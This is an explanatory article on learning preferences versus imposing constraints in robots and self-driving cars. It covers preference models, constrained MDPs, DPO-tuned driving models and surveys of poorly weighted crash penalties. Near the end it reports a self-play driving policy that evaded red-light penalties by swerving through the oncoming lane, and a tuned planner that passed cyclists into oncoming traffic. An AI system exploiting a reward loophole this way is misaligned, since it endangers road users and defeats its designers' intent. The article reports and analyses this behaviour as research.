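# Preferences and constraints in robots and self-driving vehicles: what to learn from people and what to fix as limits

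## What is the difference between learning a preference and obeying a constraint?

In preference learning, engineers show people pairs of behaviours, record which one they prefer, and train the robot or self-driving vehicle to match those choices. A constraint is a condition that engineers fix in advance and that the machine has to meet, whatever it would gain by breaking it. How near a robot arm comes to someone's hand, or how fast a car takes a bend, could be learned or constrained, so designers have to decide which approach to use for each behaviour.

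When a car follows another vehicle on a busy road, its software determines how large a gap to keep, how sharply to brake when the vehicle ahead slows, when to overtake, and whether to stop if that vehicle is a school bus letting children off. Some of these choices could reasonably depend on the passenger's taste. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the manual page for the company's driver-assistance system, lists five speed profiles the driver can choose from, ranging from Sloth, which stays under the speed limit, to Mad Max, which drives fastest and changes lanes often. Stopping for the school bus is not a matter of taste, because every US state prohibits passing one while its stop-arm is out and its red lights are flashing, according to the road-safety regulator NHTSA.

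The gap between cars is harder to classify as a preference or a constraint. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Study on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023) tested a system that keeps a set distance from the car ahead, at nine speeds from 25 to 65 mph. Nearly 80 percent of drivers were consistently comfortable with its gap. The study was designed to produce two curves, one for comfortable gaps and one for the smallest gaps drivers would accept. But even the smallest acceptable gap is an opinion, while the distance a car needs to stop depends on speed, brakes and reaction time, whatever a passenger prefers.

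Speed is also part preference and part constraint. Tesla owners could set a maximum speed until version 14 of the software replaced that setting with the profiles in 2025. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, all but confirmed that the setting will not return. The company would rather train the car to fit its occupants' preferences, though the driver still pays any speeding ticket.

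### Policies, trajectories and returns

This section uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get a high numerical score. At each time step *t*, the car is in a state $s_t$ (its speed, the gap, the positions of other vehicles) and takes an action $a_t$ (how much to brake and steer). A policy, π, is the rule that maps what the car senses to what it does. It is usually a trained network, and it may choose between actions at random with set probabilities. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory.

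A reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each step with a number. Adding up the scores along a trajectory gives its return, in which a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the rewards that come later:

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Other drivers are unpredictable, so the same policy can produce different trajectories. Training therefore maximises the expected return, $E_\pi[G]$, the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce.

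### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Few people could write down a formula for following another car comfortably, but most can tell which of two rides they liked better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method that uses such comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robot tasks and marked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. One network learned a reward function from their answers, while another, the policy, trained to maximise that reward. As the policy changed, the contractors compared new clips of its behaviour. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

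The link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $R(A)$ for the learned reward summed over clip A. The probability that a person picks A over B is then a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

If the two sums are equal, the model predicts an even split. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward function until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. People sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, and their model never gives either option more than a 95% chance. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies the same formula to self-driving cars, where annotators pick the more ethical of two trajectories.

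The formula uses only the difference between the sums. Adding a hundred points to both clips changes no prediction, so the choices don't determine a zero point or a score below which a behaviour is forbidden. Because *R* is a sum, a preference in this sense always allows trade-offs at some rate, so enough seconds of good progress make up for a second of frightening closeness.

People may not choose by summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes two clips with the same total reward, −2, and most viewers would probably still prefer one of them. The paper favours a model based on regret, meaning how far the actions in a clip fell short of the best ones available. A viewer who judges by regret can mark down a car for accelerating suddenly and needlessly towards the car ahead, even if this had no consequences.

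### Four ways to write "do not get too close"

Suppose a cost function $c(s,a)$ equals 1 for every second the car's gap is below some minimum and 0 otherwise. An engineer can use this cost in at least four ways.

The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Training maximises $E_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t (r - \lambda c)]$, where $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the time spent too close, in seconds, and the trade-off weight $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that makes up for one second too close.

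A budget keeps the cost out of the reward. The standard form is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function, a cost function and a ceiling *d*, and it asks for

$$\max_\pi\; E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

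Some constraints limit only an average over many trips. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) counts this type among the most popular in the field. Because single trips can exceed the limit, *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) places such constraints at the lowest of three levels of safety, alongside penalties. It argues that both encourage safe behaviour, whereas a hard constraint guarantees it.

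A budget can still limit the probability of a violation. If a policy averages 0.01 unsafe seconds per trip, counted in whole seconds, then at most one trip in a hundred contains any, because the chance of at least one cannot exceed the expected number. But keeping that chance to 1% does not guarantee an average of 0.01, since if one trip in a hundred contains ten unsafe seconds, the average is 0.1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers humanoid and flying robots, similarly concludes that, for its own carefully chosen cost function, meeting the budget is sufficient to meet the probability limit, but the two are not equivalent.

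A hard constraint requires $c(s_t,a_t) = 0$ for every action, at every step, with probability 1. The condition is difficult to choose. A car travelling at motorway speed five metres behind a stationary lorry has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a crash. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) handles this with the viability kernel, the set of states from which some course of action avoids failure permanently. A useful minimum gap has to keep the car inside that set, which is the purpose of the distance formula in responsibility-sensitive safety, Mobileye's formal model of careful driving.

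Last, the cost can take the top place in a priority order, which mathematicians call a lexicographic order. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms that optimise the most important objective, then use the next one only to choose among the policies that tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) starts from an outcome so bad that any extra chance of it outweighs every other gain. It proves that no single-number reward can represent such a ranking, though a pair of numbers compared in order can. A car that put collision risk first, with no tolerance at all, would not drive. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that priority orders suit only goals that nobody would trade off, and that such goals may be less common in practice.

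The four can give different results, as in a made-up example where the reward is the seconds a trip saves, there is no discounting, λ is 2 and the budget is 3 seconds.

| Trajectory | Seconds saved | Seconds too close | Penalty score | Within budget? | Meets the hard constraint? | Place in priority order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tailgates, then overtakes | 30 | 6 | **18** | no | no | 3 |
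| B: closes in briefly, then overtakes | 20 | 2 | 16 | **yes** | no | 2 |
| C: hangs back | 5 | 0 | 5 | yes | **yes** | **1** |

The penalty selects A. The budget rules out A and leaves B as the fastest single trajectory. The hard constraint and the priority order both select C.

With a penalty, the choice depends entirely on the weight. A weight between 2.5 and 7.5 selects B, and a weight above 7.5 selects C, as the hard constraint does. Massiani and colleagues prove a general version of this for systems without randomness. They show that some finite penalty on failure always reproduces the hard constraint, and that larger penalties do not make the solution worse. Designers often cannot compute how large the penalty must be, though. *CSPO* (2026), which studies penalties for exceeding a budget, reports that smooth penalties typically match the budget exactly only as the weight goes to infinity,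 and that large weights can still make training noisy and the policy overcautious.

Because the budget limits only the average, a policy can exceed it on some trips. Driving A on one trip in four and B on the others averages exactly 3 seconds too close and saves 22.5 seconds, which beats driving B every time. But on each A trip, the car spends twice the budget inside the minimum gap. No weight reliably reproduces this policy. At λ = 2.5, A and B both score 15, so every mixture of them also scores 15, as does driving A on every trip. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows that in general the best policy for a CMDP may have to randomise, and that combining the budget and the reward into a single reward does not single out that policy, even with the ideal weight. He adds that randomised decisions are hard to defend in autonomous driving, where people will want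 someone to account for them.

Now suppose a lorry cuts in and C is no longer possible. The penalty still selects A, and the budget works as before. The priority order now selects B, the less bad of the two remaining options. The hard constraint permits neither, so its designer needs to have decided beforehand what the car does then.

### Source, form and enforcement

People who argue over preferences and constraints often confuse three questions. The first is where a requirement comes from, which may be people's wishes, the law or physics. The second is how engineers represent it, for example in one of the four forms above. The third is when it is enforced, either during training or at run time, while the machine is moving.

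Both preferences and constraints can be learned from data or written by hand. Brunke and colleagues set up the general problem so that the task's cost function and its safety constraints may both be partly unknown at the start and learned from data. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021) infers an unwritten constraint from demonstrations of the task, then plans movements that satisfy it with a specified probability. An engineer can also write a preference entirely by hand, for example by setting a weight for smooth braking without consulting a passenger. Whether engineers use a preference or a constraint also doesn't reveal their purpose. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) composes whole robot tasks out of constraints, mainly to spare engineers the tuning of reward weights.

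The school-bus rule comes from the law, but it is not necessarily a hard constraint in the software. A developer could train a policy only on recordings of drivers who stop for buses, which would make the rule one learned tendency among many. A CMDP's budget likewise shapes the policy during training, but no part of the car checks the budget afterwards unless someone builds a component to do so. Such a component is a shield, or safety filter, which checks each proposed action at run time and replaces the unsafe ones.

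*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where a single violation is catastrophic, as in a collision. It accepts soft limits where they express a preference or where the machine can recover from a violation, such as a slight overshoot in speed. Hard limits need an accurate model of the machine and reduce performance somewhat. The review advises using soft penalties during training and a hard filter at run time. In a car following another, the policy would learn from passengers how much room feels comfortable, and a separate component would brake whenever the gap approached the distance the car needs to stop.

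## What do people's comparisons teach a robot well, and what do they miss?

Engineers can use Christiano and colleagues' method to teach a car to keep a gap that passengers find comfortable. People compare pairs of clips, a network fits a reward function to their choices, and the policy trains on that reward. People then compare clips of the policy's new behavior, and the process repeats. They can also call two clips equal or say that they can't compare them, and the program discards only the pairs they can't compare.

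When the network fits the reward function, each answer adds a loss of −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the network gave the clip the person picked. If the network gave one clip 88% and the person picks it, the loss is 0.13. If the person picks the other clip, the loss is 2.1, so confident mistakes change the reward function most.

If the program chose the next pairs at random, many answers would only confirm what the reward function already predicts. Christiano and colleagues therefore fit several reward networks, each to a different random sample of the answers, and use each one to predict the winners of many candidate pairs. People then judge the pairs on which the predictions differ most. The researchers call this method a crude approximation and report that it made the results worse in some tasks.

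The loop has to repeat because a policy in training finds behaviour that nobody has judged. A reward function fitted only to early clips might score large gaps between cars so highly that it favours a car that stops on an empty motorway. Once the policy starts doing this, people see it in new clips and judge it worse than the alternatives. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's experience, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks.

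### Choosing the most useful question

Also in 2017, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, applied comparisons to simulated driving. The learning is active because the program selects the questions whose answers should narrow down the reward function the most. A follow-up, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), selects such questions in groups.

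Suppose the only unknown is the trade-off weight, which is the number of seconds a ride must save to make up for one second too close to the car ahead, and suppose it lies between 0 and 16. The program offers a passenger two rides, one of which saves 8 seconds but spends one second too close. If the passenger picks that ride, the weight is probably below 8, and the program next offers a saving of 4 seconds. Four consistent answers narrow the range to one second. People are not fully consistent, so real systems keep a probability for each possible weight instead of ruling any out.

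When a robot has more than one unknown to learn, its reward becomes a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance to other cars. Katz, Maleki and colleagues explain in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) that engineers typically code these features by hand and use comparisons only to find each user's weights. If the engineers leave out something passengers care about, no set of weights can represent it. Katz and colleagues added a feature that a neural network learns from the comparisons, and the resulting reward predicted people's choices better in a driving scenario.

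The features often mix taste with safety. A thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), uses five driving features meant to encode safety and traffic rules: closeness to the road's edge, speed, position in the lane, alignment with the road and closeness to other cars. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) also treats following distance as a preference, along with lane, speed and acceleration. Closeness to other cars gets a weight like every other feature, unless engineers use people's answers to infer a limit instead.

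### Who does the comparing?

Newer systems often skip the separate reward function. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), engineers start from a policy $\pi_0$ that already imitates human behaviour and adjust it to a new policy π, using

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right]\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function of the Bradley-Terry model, and β sets the strength of the preference update. The formula replaces a behaviour's reward with a measure of how much more likely the new policy makes it than the old one did. Training then raises the probability of the preferred behaviour relative to the rejected one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey driving models tuned this way in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* and find that they differ mainly in how engineers build the pairs and adapt the loss to driving.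 For many of these models, engineers build the pairs without asking people to compare behaviours. Some rank trajectories with safety rules or a vision-language model (a network that interprets images and text), and others use the moments when a human driver took over.

Research on robot arms has followed the same course. In *GRAPE*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tuned OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They considered human ranking too slow and expensive. Instead, one AI model splits each task into stages and another writes a cost function for each stage, such as a penalty for collisions. The program ranks the robot's attempts by these costs, by whether they succeeded and by the probability the VLA assigned to them. It then pairs the best attempts with the worst, and the cycle repeats.

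Over 300 trials on a real robot, the tuned model succeeded 50% of the time, while the same model trained only to imitate succeeded 32% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tuned a version to put more emphasis on avoiding collisions. Its collision rate fell from 53% to 30%, and its success rate rose from 35% to 54%. A version tuned for efficiency needed fewer steps but collided in 58% of trials. The ranking clearly changes how often the arm hits things, but it does not work as a fixed limit, since even the version tuned to avoid collisions still had them in 30% of trials.

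*Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that GRAPE needs pairs of attempts made under the same conditions, which it considers infeasible to collect in the real world. Its own method learns instead from the moments when a person steps in to correct the robot. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the pairs but has a vision-language model judge them. Such models often abstain when two clips are hard to tell apart, so SPEAR selects pairs that are informative and easy to distinguish. It averaged 89% success on manipulation benchmarks, 23 percentage points above the alternatives, and learned three tasks entirely on a real two-armed robot.

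In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), who worked partly at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, also found human labeling inefficient. After trying to label driving styles manually, they searched instead for moments when drivers had taken over because the system was too aggressive or too cautious. This gave them 3,835 training clips of "aggressive" driving. The reward depended only on how closely the planned path matched the human driver's.

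People made pairwise choices only in the evaluation. Five professional annotators compared plans for 199 scenes, chosen because the original model had missed the desired style in them. The annotators didn't know which model had made each plan, and in 75% of comparisons they judged the tuned plan to match that style at least as well.

### What people say, do and choose

Training a car on its owner's driving assumes that the owner wants to be driven that way. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student drove a 9.6-mile course and, in a later session, rode through parts of it as a passenger in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that students wouldn't recognise their own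 driving by its quirks.

Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Depending on the task, 80 to 93% of them preferred the style they believed was theirs, but 46 to 67% had misidentified their own style. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they believed was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style. One participant, riding in a replay of their own driving, complained that the car had left more room than they would have.

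The study was small, its participants were mostly aged 18 to 24, and the simulator did not move. The shift towards caution was significant in only two of the four tasks, so the preference depends on the situation as well as the person. Most survey respondents have since said, similarly, that they want a less aggressive version of their own driving. But these are self-reports, and Basu's participants were often wrong about themselves. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) cites the preference for a more timid car as a reason to learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations.

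Several recent systems still rely on what people say or do. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) expect people to want a car that resembles their own habits, but also use preference learning, with some rule-made comparisons, to place each user on a single scale of driving style. In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded thirty drivers in twenty simulated scenarios and combined the recordings with a questionnaire about each driver's background and habits. Ten evaluators then rated how closely the car's driving resembled each person's. For the four drivers reported, average ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for an earlier method. This is good evidence that the car can imitate someone, but the evaluators did not rate whether that person would enjoy the ride.

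*Drive My Way* also responds to spoken-style requests such as "I'm late for work". A language model converts the request into reward weights and thresholds, and experts review them. One threshold is for time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. An aggressive request lowers this threshold, which the paper describes as "directly tuning the model's safety margins". The car succeeded on 67% of test routes with aggressive requests and 72% with conservative ones.

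### Behaviours that suit comparisons

Comparisons work best when the behaviour is a matter of taste, the user can judge it, and mistakes do little damage. Ride comfort meets all three conditions. Passengers notice sharp braking, and if the car gets it wrong, they are somewhat annoyed until their next answer corrects it. Route choice is similar, since people differ on whether avoiding a motorway is worth five extra minutes.

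Comparisons are also well suited to teaching a robot the height, speed and handle direction to use when it hands someone a cup, because the person receiving it knows at once whether the movement felt awkward. Using comparisons to learn how hard the gripper may press on the person's fingers is risky, because by the time they object they may be hurt.

*Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) makes a similar distinction for cars between goals that engineers can measure (travel time, energy use and safe distances) and goals that depend on the passenger (comfort, perceived safety and driving style). Its experiments used a simulated passenger with known tastes, so they show that the method can recover a preference, but they didn't test whether real passengers' preferences are stable enough to recover.

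Some evidence suggests that pace is more a matter of taste than lane-keeping. *DriveCritic* (2025) compares human drivers' trajectories with alternatives. The human driver's trajectory was preferred in 92% of the 663 pairs that traded lane-keeping against progress, but in 60% of the 503 pairs that differed only in progress. However, the labels are not purely human, because *DriveJudge* (2026) reports that GPT-4 annotated the validation set and people verified it.

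People's comparisons can teach a self-driving car only part of courtesy. A passenger can say whether letting another car merge felt polite or annoyingly slow, but the comparisons leave out the driver of the other car, who benefits from the courtesy.

### Rare harm

Suppose one clip in 100,000 contains a collision. A set of 5,000 comparisons, with two clips in each, contains 0.1 collisions on average and has a 90% chance of containing none. Collecting a hundred collisions would take about five million comparisons, or more than 5,500 hours of work at four seconds per comparison.

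Active queries do not necessarily help. The program can only select from existing clips, and it favours those that the reward networks score differently. If none of the networks has been trained on a crash, they may all give the same harmless score to the moments before a crash.

The usual response is to search for dangerous moments instead of waiting for them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this with recorded driving. In one test, automatic filters reduced 6.4 million miles to 6,888, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those. The full dataset holds 4,021 twenty-second scenes with hazards such as a cyclist losing control or debris in the road. For the validation scenes, trained raters score three possible trajectories from 0 to 10. They deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency. They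 can deduct more when faults combine.

Training on these ratings can improve a model's plans, at least as measured by other ratings. Poutine, a model trained with the rater score as its reward, scored 7.99 on the benchmark, while AutoVLA, trained to stay close to the recorded path, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute much of Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning to its reward, although the two models also used different training data. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) still used the benchmark in October 2026.

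The test doesn't measure crashes, because it compares planned paths with rated ones and no car drives them. The lowest possible score is 4, so the worst possible plan loses six points, the same as six plans combined that each brake once unnecessarily.

Simulation can also supply near-misses, and the GRAPE results suggest that training on failures can work. But the robot arm collided in half its trials, so there were many failures to learn from, and it hit objects rather than people. Engineers can also generate unsafe examples and have a program mark them as worse. Yang and colleagues describe one such method, DriveDPO, which combines similarity to human driving with rule-based safety scores so that the model avoids trajectories that look human but are unsafe. This provides the missing examples, but whoever wrote the rules now decides what counts as safe.

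### The people outside the car

The annotators in Li and colleagues' study judged whether a plan was suitably aggressive. In one of the paper's examples, the original model stays behind some vulnerable road users (a category that includes pedestrians and cyclists). After tuning, it plans to pass them by moving into the opposite lane, where another vehicle is approaching. This is an improvement by the study's standard, but neither the people being overtaken nor the oncoming driver had a say in it.

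Recruiting cyclists as raters still leaves open how much their answers should count, and whoever chooses the mix of raters in effect decides how the car treats cyclists. Imagine that passengers choose a quick, close pass over waiting 70% of the time, and cyclists choose it 10% of the time. If four-fifths of the raters are passengers, the pass wins 58% of all comparisons, and a reward function fitted to the pooled answers scores it higher than waiting. With equal numbers of each, the pass wins 40%, and the car waits.

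*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate reward function to each user's comparisons instead of pooling them. The same technique could keep the cyclists' objections separate from other people's preferences, though an engineer would still have to decide whether those objections can rule out a manoeuvre or only count against it. Waymo's trained raters partly represent other road users, because their instructions cover collisions, near-misses and traffic law. Xu and colleagues did not test whether cyclists or pedestrians would give the same scores.

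### Outcomes and risks

If a close pass ends in a collision once in a thousand attempts, the other 999 recordings show a quick, smooth manoeuvre, and raters who judge by what happened will prefer it to waiting. Waymo's raters have a similar problem because they see how each planned path fits with what other road users did next. They can deduct points for a near-miss, but a cyclist who rode straight on in the recording does so under every plan, even one that leaves little room for a swerve.

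Passengers' feelings are no more reliable as a measure of risk. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) assumes that a passenger prefers whichever ride had the higher average emotion score, so passengers don't have to remember and compare whole trips. So far the passengers are simulated. A real passenger who didn't notice the car tailgating because they were reading a message would stay calm, and the system would record a good ride despite the risk.

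Asking for reasons might reveal some of these cases. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) had participants compare self-driving cars' behaviour and give their confidence and a reason with every choice. An engineer could then separate choices explained by "it got there faster" from those explained by "it left no room to stop". Engineers could also show raters the same pass with several simulated endings, including one in which the cyclist swerves. Raters could then say how much worse that ending is, but an estimate of how often cyclists swerve has to come from traffic data.

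## Why do weighted goals put the wrong price on rare harm?

Engineers can write a reward function by hand instead of fitting one to people's choices, adding points for progress and subtracting points for collisions. The weights determine how much progress makes up for a crash. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out what published weights imply. They surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied 10 closely, usually writing to the authors for missing details. Nine of the ten gave enough information to calculate returns. In the tenth, collisions seemed impossible.

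Almost anyone would choose a car that stays parked over one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. But seven of the nine reward functions tested gave the crash a higher score.

One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, in 2017. It gave 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for a collision that did the maximum damage, so a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress made up for the damage. Knox and colleagues estimated that a 1 km trip with a crash halfway scored 501, while a parked car scored 0. The crash also ended the trip, which lost the car about 500 points it could have earned in the second half, so a policy able to finish safely would still score best.

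The nine papers date from 2017 to 2020, so these results describe early research. One of the seven was about a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply to it. They also had to assume trip lengths and speeds for several papers, and they left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training.

### How many crashes are worth the trip?

A reward function can score a crash below staying parked and still reward driving that crashes far too often. To measure this, Knox and colleagues add a third trip, in which the car arrives safely. They then calculate the indifference point, the mix of safe arrivals and crashes that scores the same, on average, as staying parked.

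Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 100 per collision, and the trip is 10 km long. Parking scores 0, arriving safely scores 10, and crashing halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95. If *p* is the proportion of trips that end safely, driving and parking score the same when

$$10p - 95(1-p) = 0$$

This gives *p* = 95/105, or 9.5 safe trips for every crash. The safe trips cover 95 km and the trip that ends in a crash covers 5 km, so the indifference point is one collision per 100 km. A car that crashes less often than this scores higher by driving than by staying parked.

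At 1 point per kilometre, a penalty of *C* points puts the indifference point at one collision per *C* kilometres, whatever the length of the trip. Knox and colleagues' estimates imply that 16- and 17-year-olds, the American age group that crashes most, have roughly one police-reported collision per 75,000 km. Matching even these drivers would take a penalty of about 75,000 points. An engineer who wanted a car more than ten times as safe, with one collision per 800,000 km, would need a penalty of 800,000 points.

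The penalty also matters in the middle of a trip. If an obstacle blocks the car's lane at the halfway point, waiting forever earns nothing more, while squeezing past earns the remaining 5 points. With a penalty of 100, squeezing past scores better whenever the chance of a collision is below 4.8%. With a penalty of 800,000, the chance must be below about 1 in 160,000.

Two of the nine reward functions scored the crash below parking. Their indifference points, the collision rates at which driving and parking scored the same, were one collision per 1.02 km and one per 0.11 km. The stricter function subtracted about 2,300 points for a crash at the car's average speed, but it also subtracted a point for every second that passed. A parked car lost 120 points before time ran out, while a successful 40-metre trip lost only 31. Each success therefore gained 89 points over parking, and about 25 successes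 made up for a crash.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers by multiplying the overall rate for that age group by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers.

### Knox and colleagues' eight checks

These two tests are from a list of eight. Failing any of the first four in the table shows a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

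| Check | What can go wrong | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The car earns points for how it drives, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of for results | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Order of preference | A clearly worse trip scores higher | 7 of 9 |
| Indifference point | Driving scores above parking despite too many crashes | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour earns extra points | No catastrophic cases |
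| Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something that matters, such as passengers' comfort | No count |
| Double counting | Two penalties cover the same damage | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the trained car behaves well | All 8 whose authors described the process |
| Incomplete description | Readers cannot reconstruct the task | 9 of 10 |

Trial and error helps explain the low penalties. A designer who adjusts the weights until the car drives acceptably in a short training run never has to work out how many crashes would be acceptable under those weights. Shaping causes a different problem because it builds in rules of thumb that can be wrong in an emergency. For example, one of the papers penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

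### Have reward functions improved?

Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most designers still simply added up the terms or tuned the weights by hand. The simplest collision penalties were the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. The only method it found for validating a reward function was Knox and colleagues' list, which people have to apply manually.

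Several reward functions from 2025 have the same weakness. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only those two terms, driving scores better on average than staying parked until 62.5% of trips end with the car hitting someone. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving and subtracts 50 for a collision, which puts the limit at two trips in three. Both rewards include other terms, such as progress or smoothness, that would shift these figures. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision, after which the car can keep going. A car that hits one vehicle and then arrives scores 0.25, which is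 better than staying parked.

Some newer designs do better on the first test. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds, and a collision sets the score for that stretch to −5. A crash therefore scores below standing still, which scores 0. But if full progress counts as 1 point per tenth of a second, a flawless stretch scores about 27 points, enough to offset five crashes.

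*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward function designed partly in response to Knox and colleagues. It adds a penalty that grows as the car gets dangerously close to other vehicles, using distances adapted from responsibility-sensitive safety. The car can then learn from near-misses, which are far more common than crashes. At simulated junctions with half the maximum traffic, cars crashed in 42.5% of runs with a reward for progress and obeying traffic rules, and in 19.6% with the added penalty. In the heaviest traffic, the rate fell from 61.9% to 38.8%. This is a large improvement, but the crash rates are still very high. The penalty for a crash is also still low, since a full-speed collision loses 50 points and reaching the goal earns up to 50.

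### The case for weights

Every driver accepts some risk, because only staying at home would avoid it entirely. Knox and colleagues don't object to trade-offs between outcomes that people care about. In their example, a car rewarded for saving fuel might accelerate less, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. If the weights are right, though, fuel is worth so little compared with a collision that the effect on safety is negligible. On this view, the seven failures result from careless design, and better weights would fix them.

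Some researchers also choose low penalties deliberately. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) cites Knox and colleagues, yet its reward function fails the first test. Completing a route earns 100 points, and a collision ends the run and subtracts 1 point, so a crash halfway scores 49 and parking scores 0. The penalty is small because the car crashes constantly early in training, and a large one would punish it for starting to drive. *DriveMind* (2025) found a similar problem when it tested policies whose only reward was a penalty for collisions. They barely moved, and a reward that combined progress with a heavy collision penalty often made the car too cautious.

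Jaeger and colleagues argue that a reward only needs to be right about which policy scores highest. Under theirs, finishing the route without a collision or other violation earns the full 100 points, more than either crashing or parking. In simulation, their policy had 85% fewer collisions with vehicles and 98% fewer with pedestrians than Roach, an earlier system with a more complicated reward.

Gigaflow is an even stronger example. It learned through self-play, in which copies of the policy drove the simulated cars and learned from encountering one another, and it drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce it with a similar reward. At their highest setting, a collision at 36 km/h lost the car 2 points, as much as it earned from eight waypoints, or about 40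 seconds of driving. The collision also ended the run. Their better policy hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow on standard tests, though it did much worse overall. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car avoided the penalty by using the oncoming lane to drive around the stop line.

A small penalty can therefore produce safe driving when the car can avoid crashes while giving up almost no reward. It works less well when every option carries some risk. Under Jaeger and colleagues' reward, a car that crashes loses whatever points it could still earn, plus 1 more. With 1% of the route left, it loses only 2 points, although a pedestrian hit then is hurt just as badly as one hit at the start.

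Engineers could choose the weights more carefully by expressing them in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure it uses to judge whether a small reduction in fatal risk is worth its cost. Suppose that passing a cyclist closely saves a passenger one minute, worth 50 cents. Counting only deaths, the pass is worthwhile if it adds less than about a 1 in 23 million chance of killing the cyclist. That limit is far more sensible than any the published weights would give, although the cyclist bears the risk for the passenger's benefit. However, it means training a car with a penalty 23 million times as large as the benefit.

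### Why is a large penalty hard to learn from?

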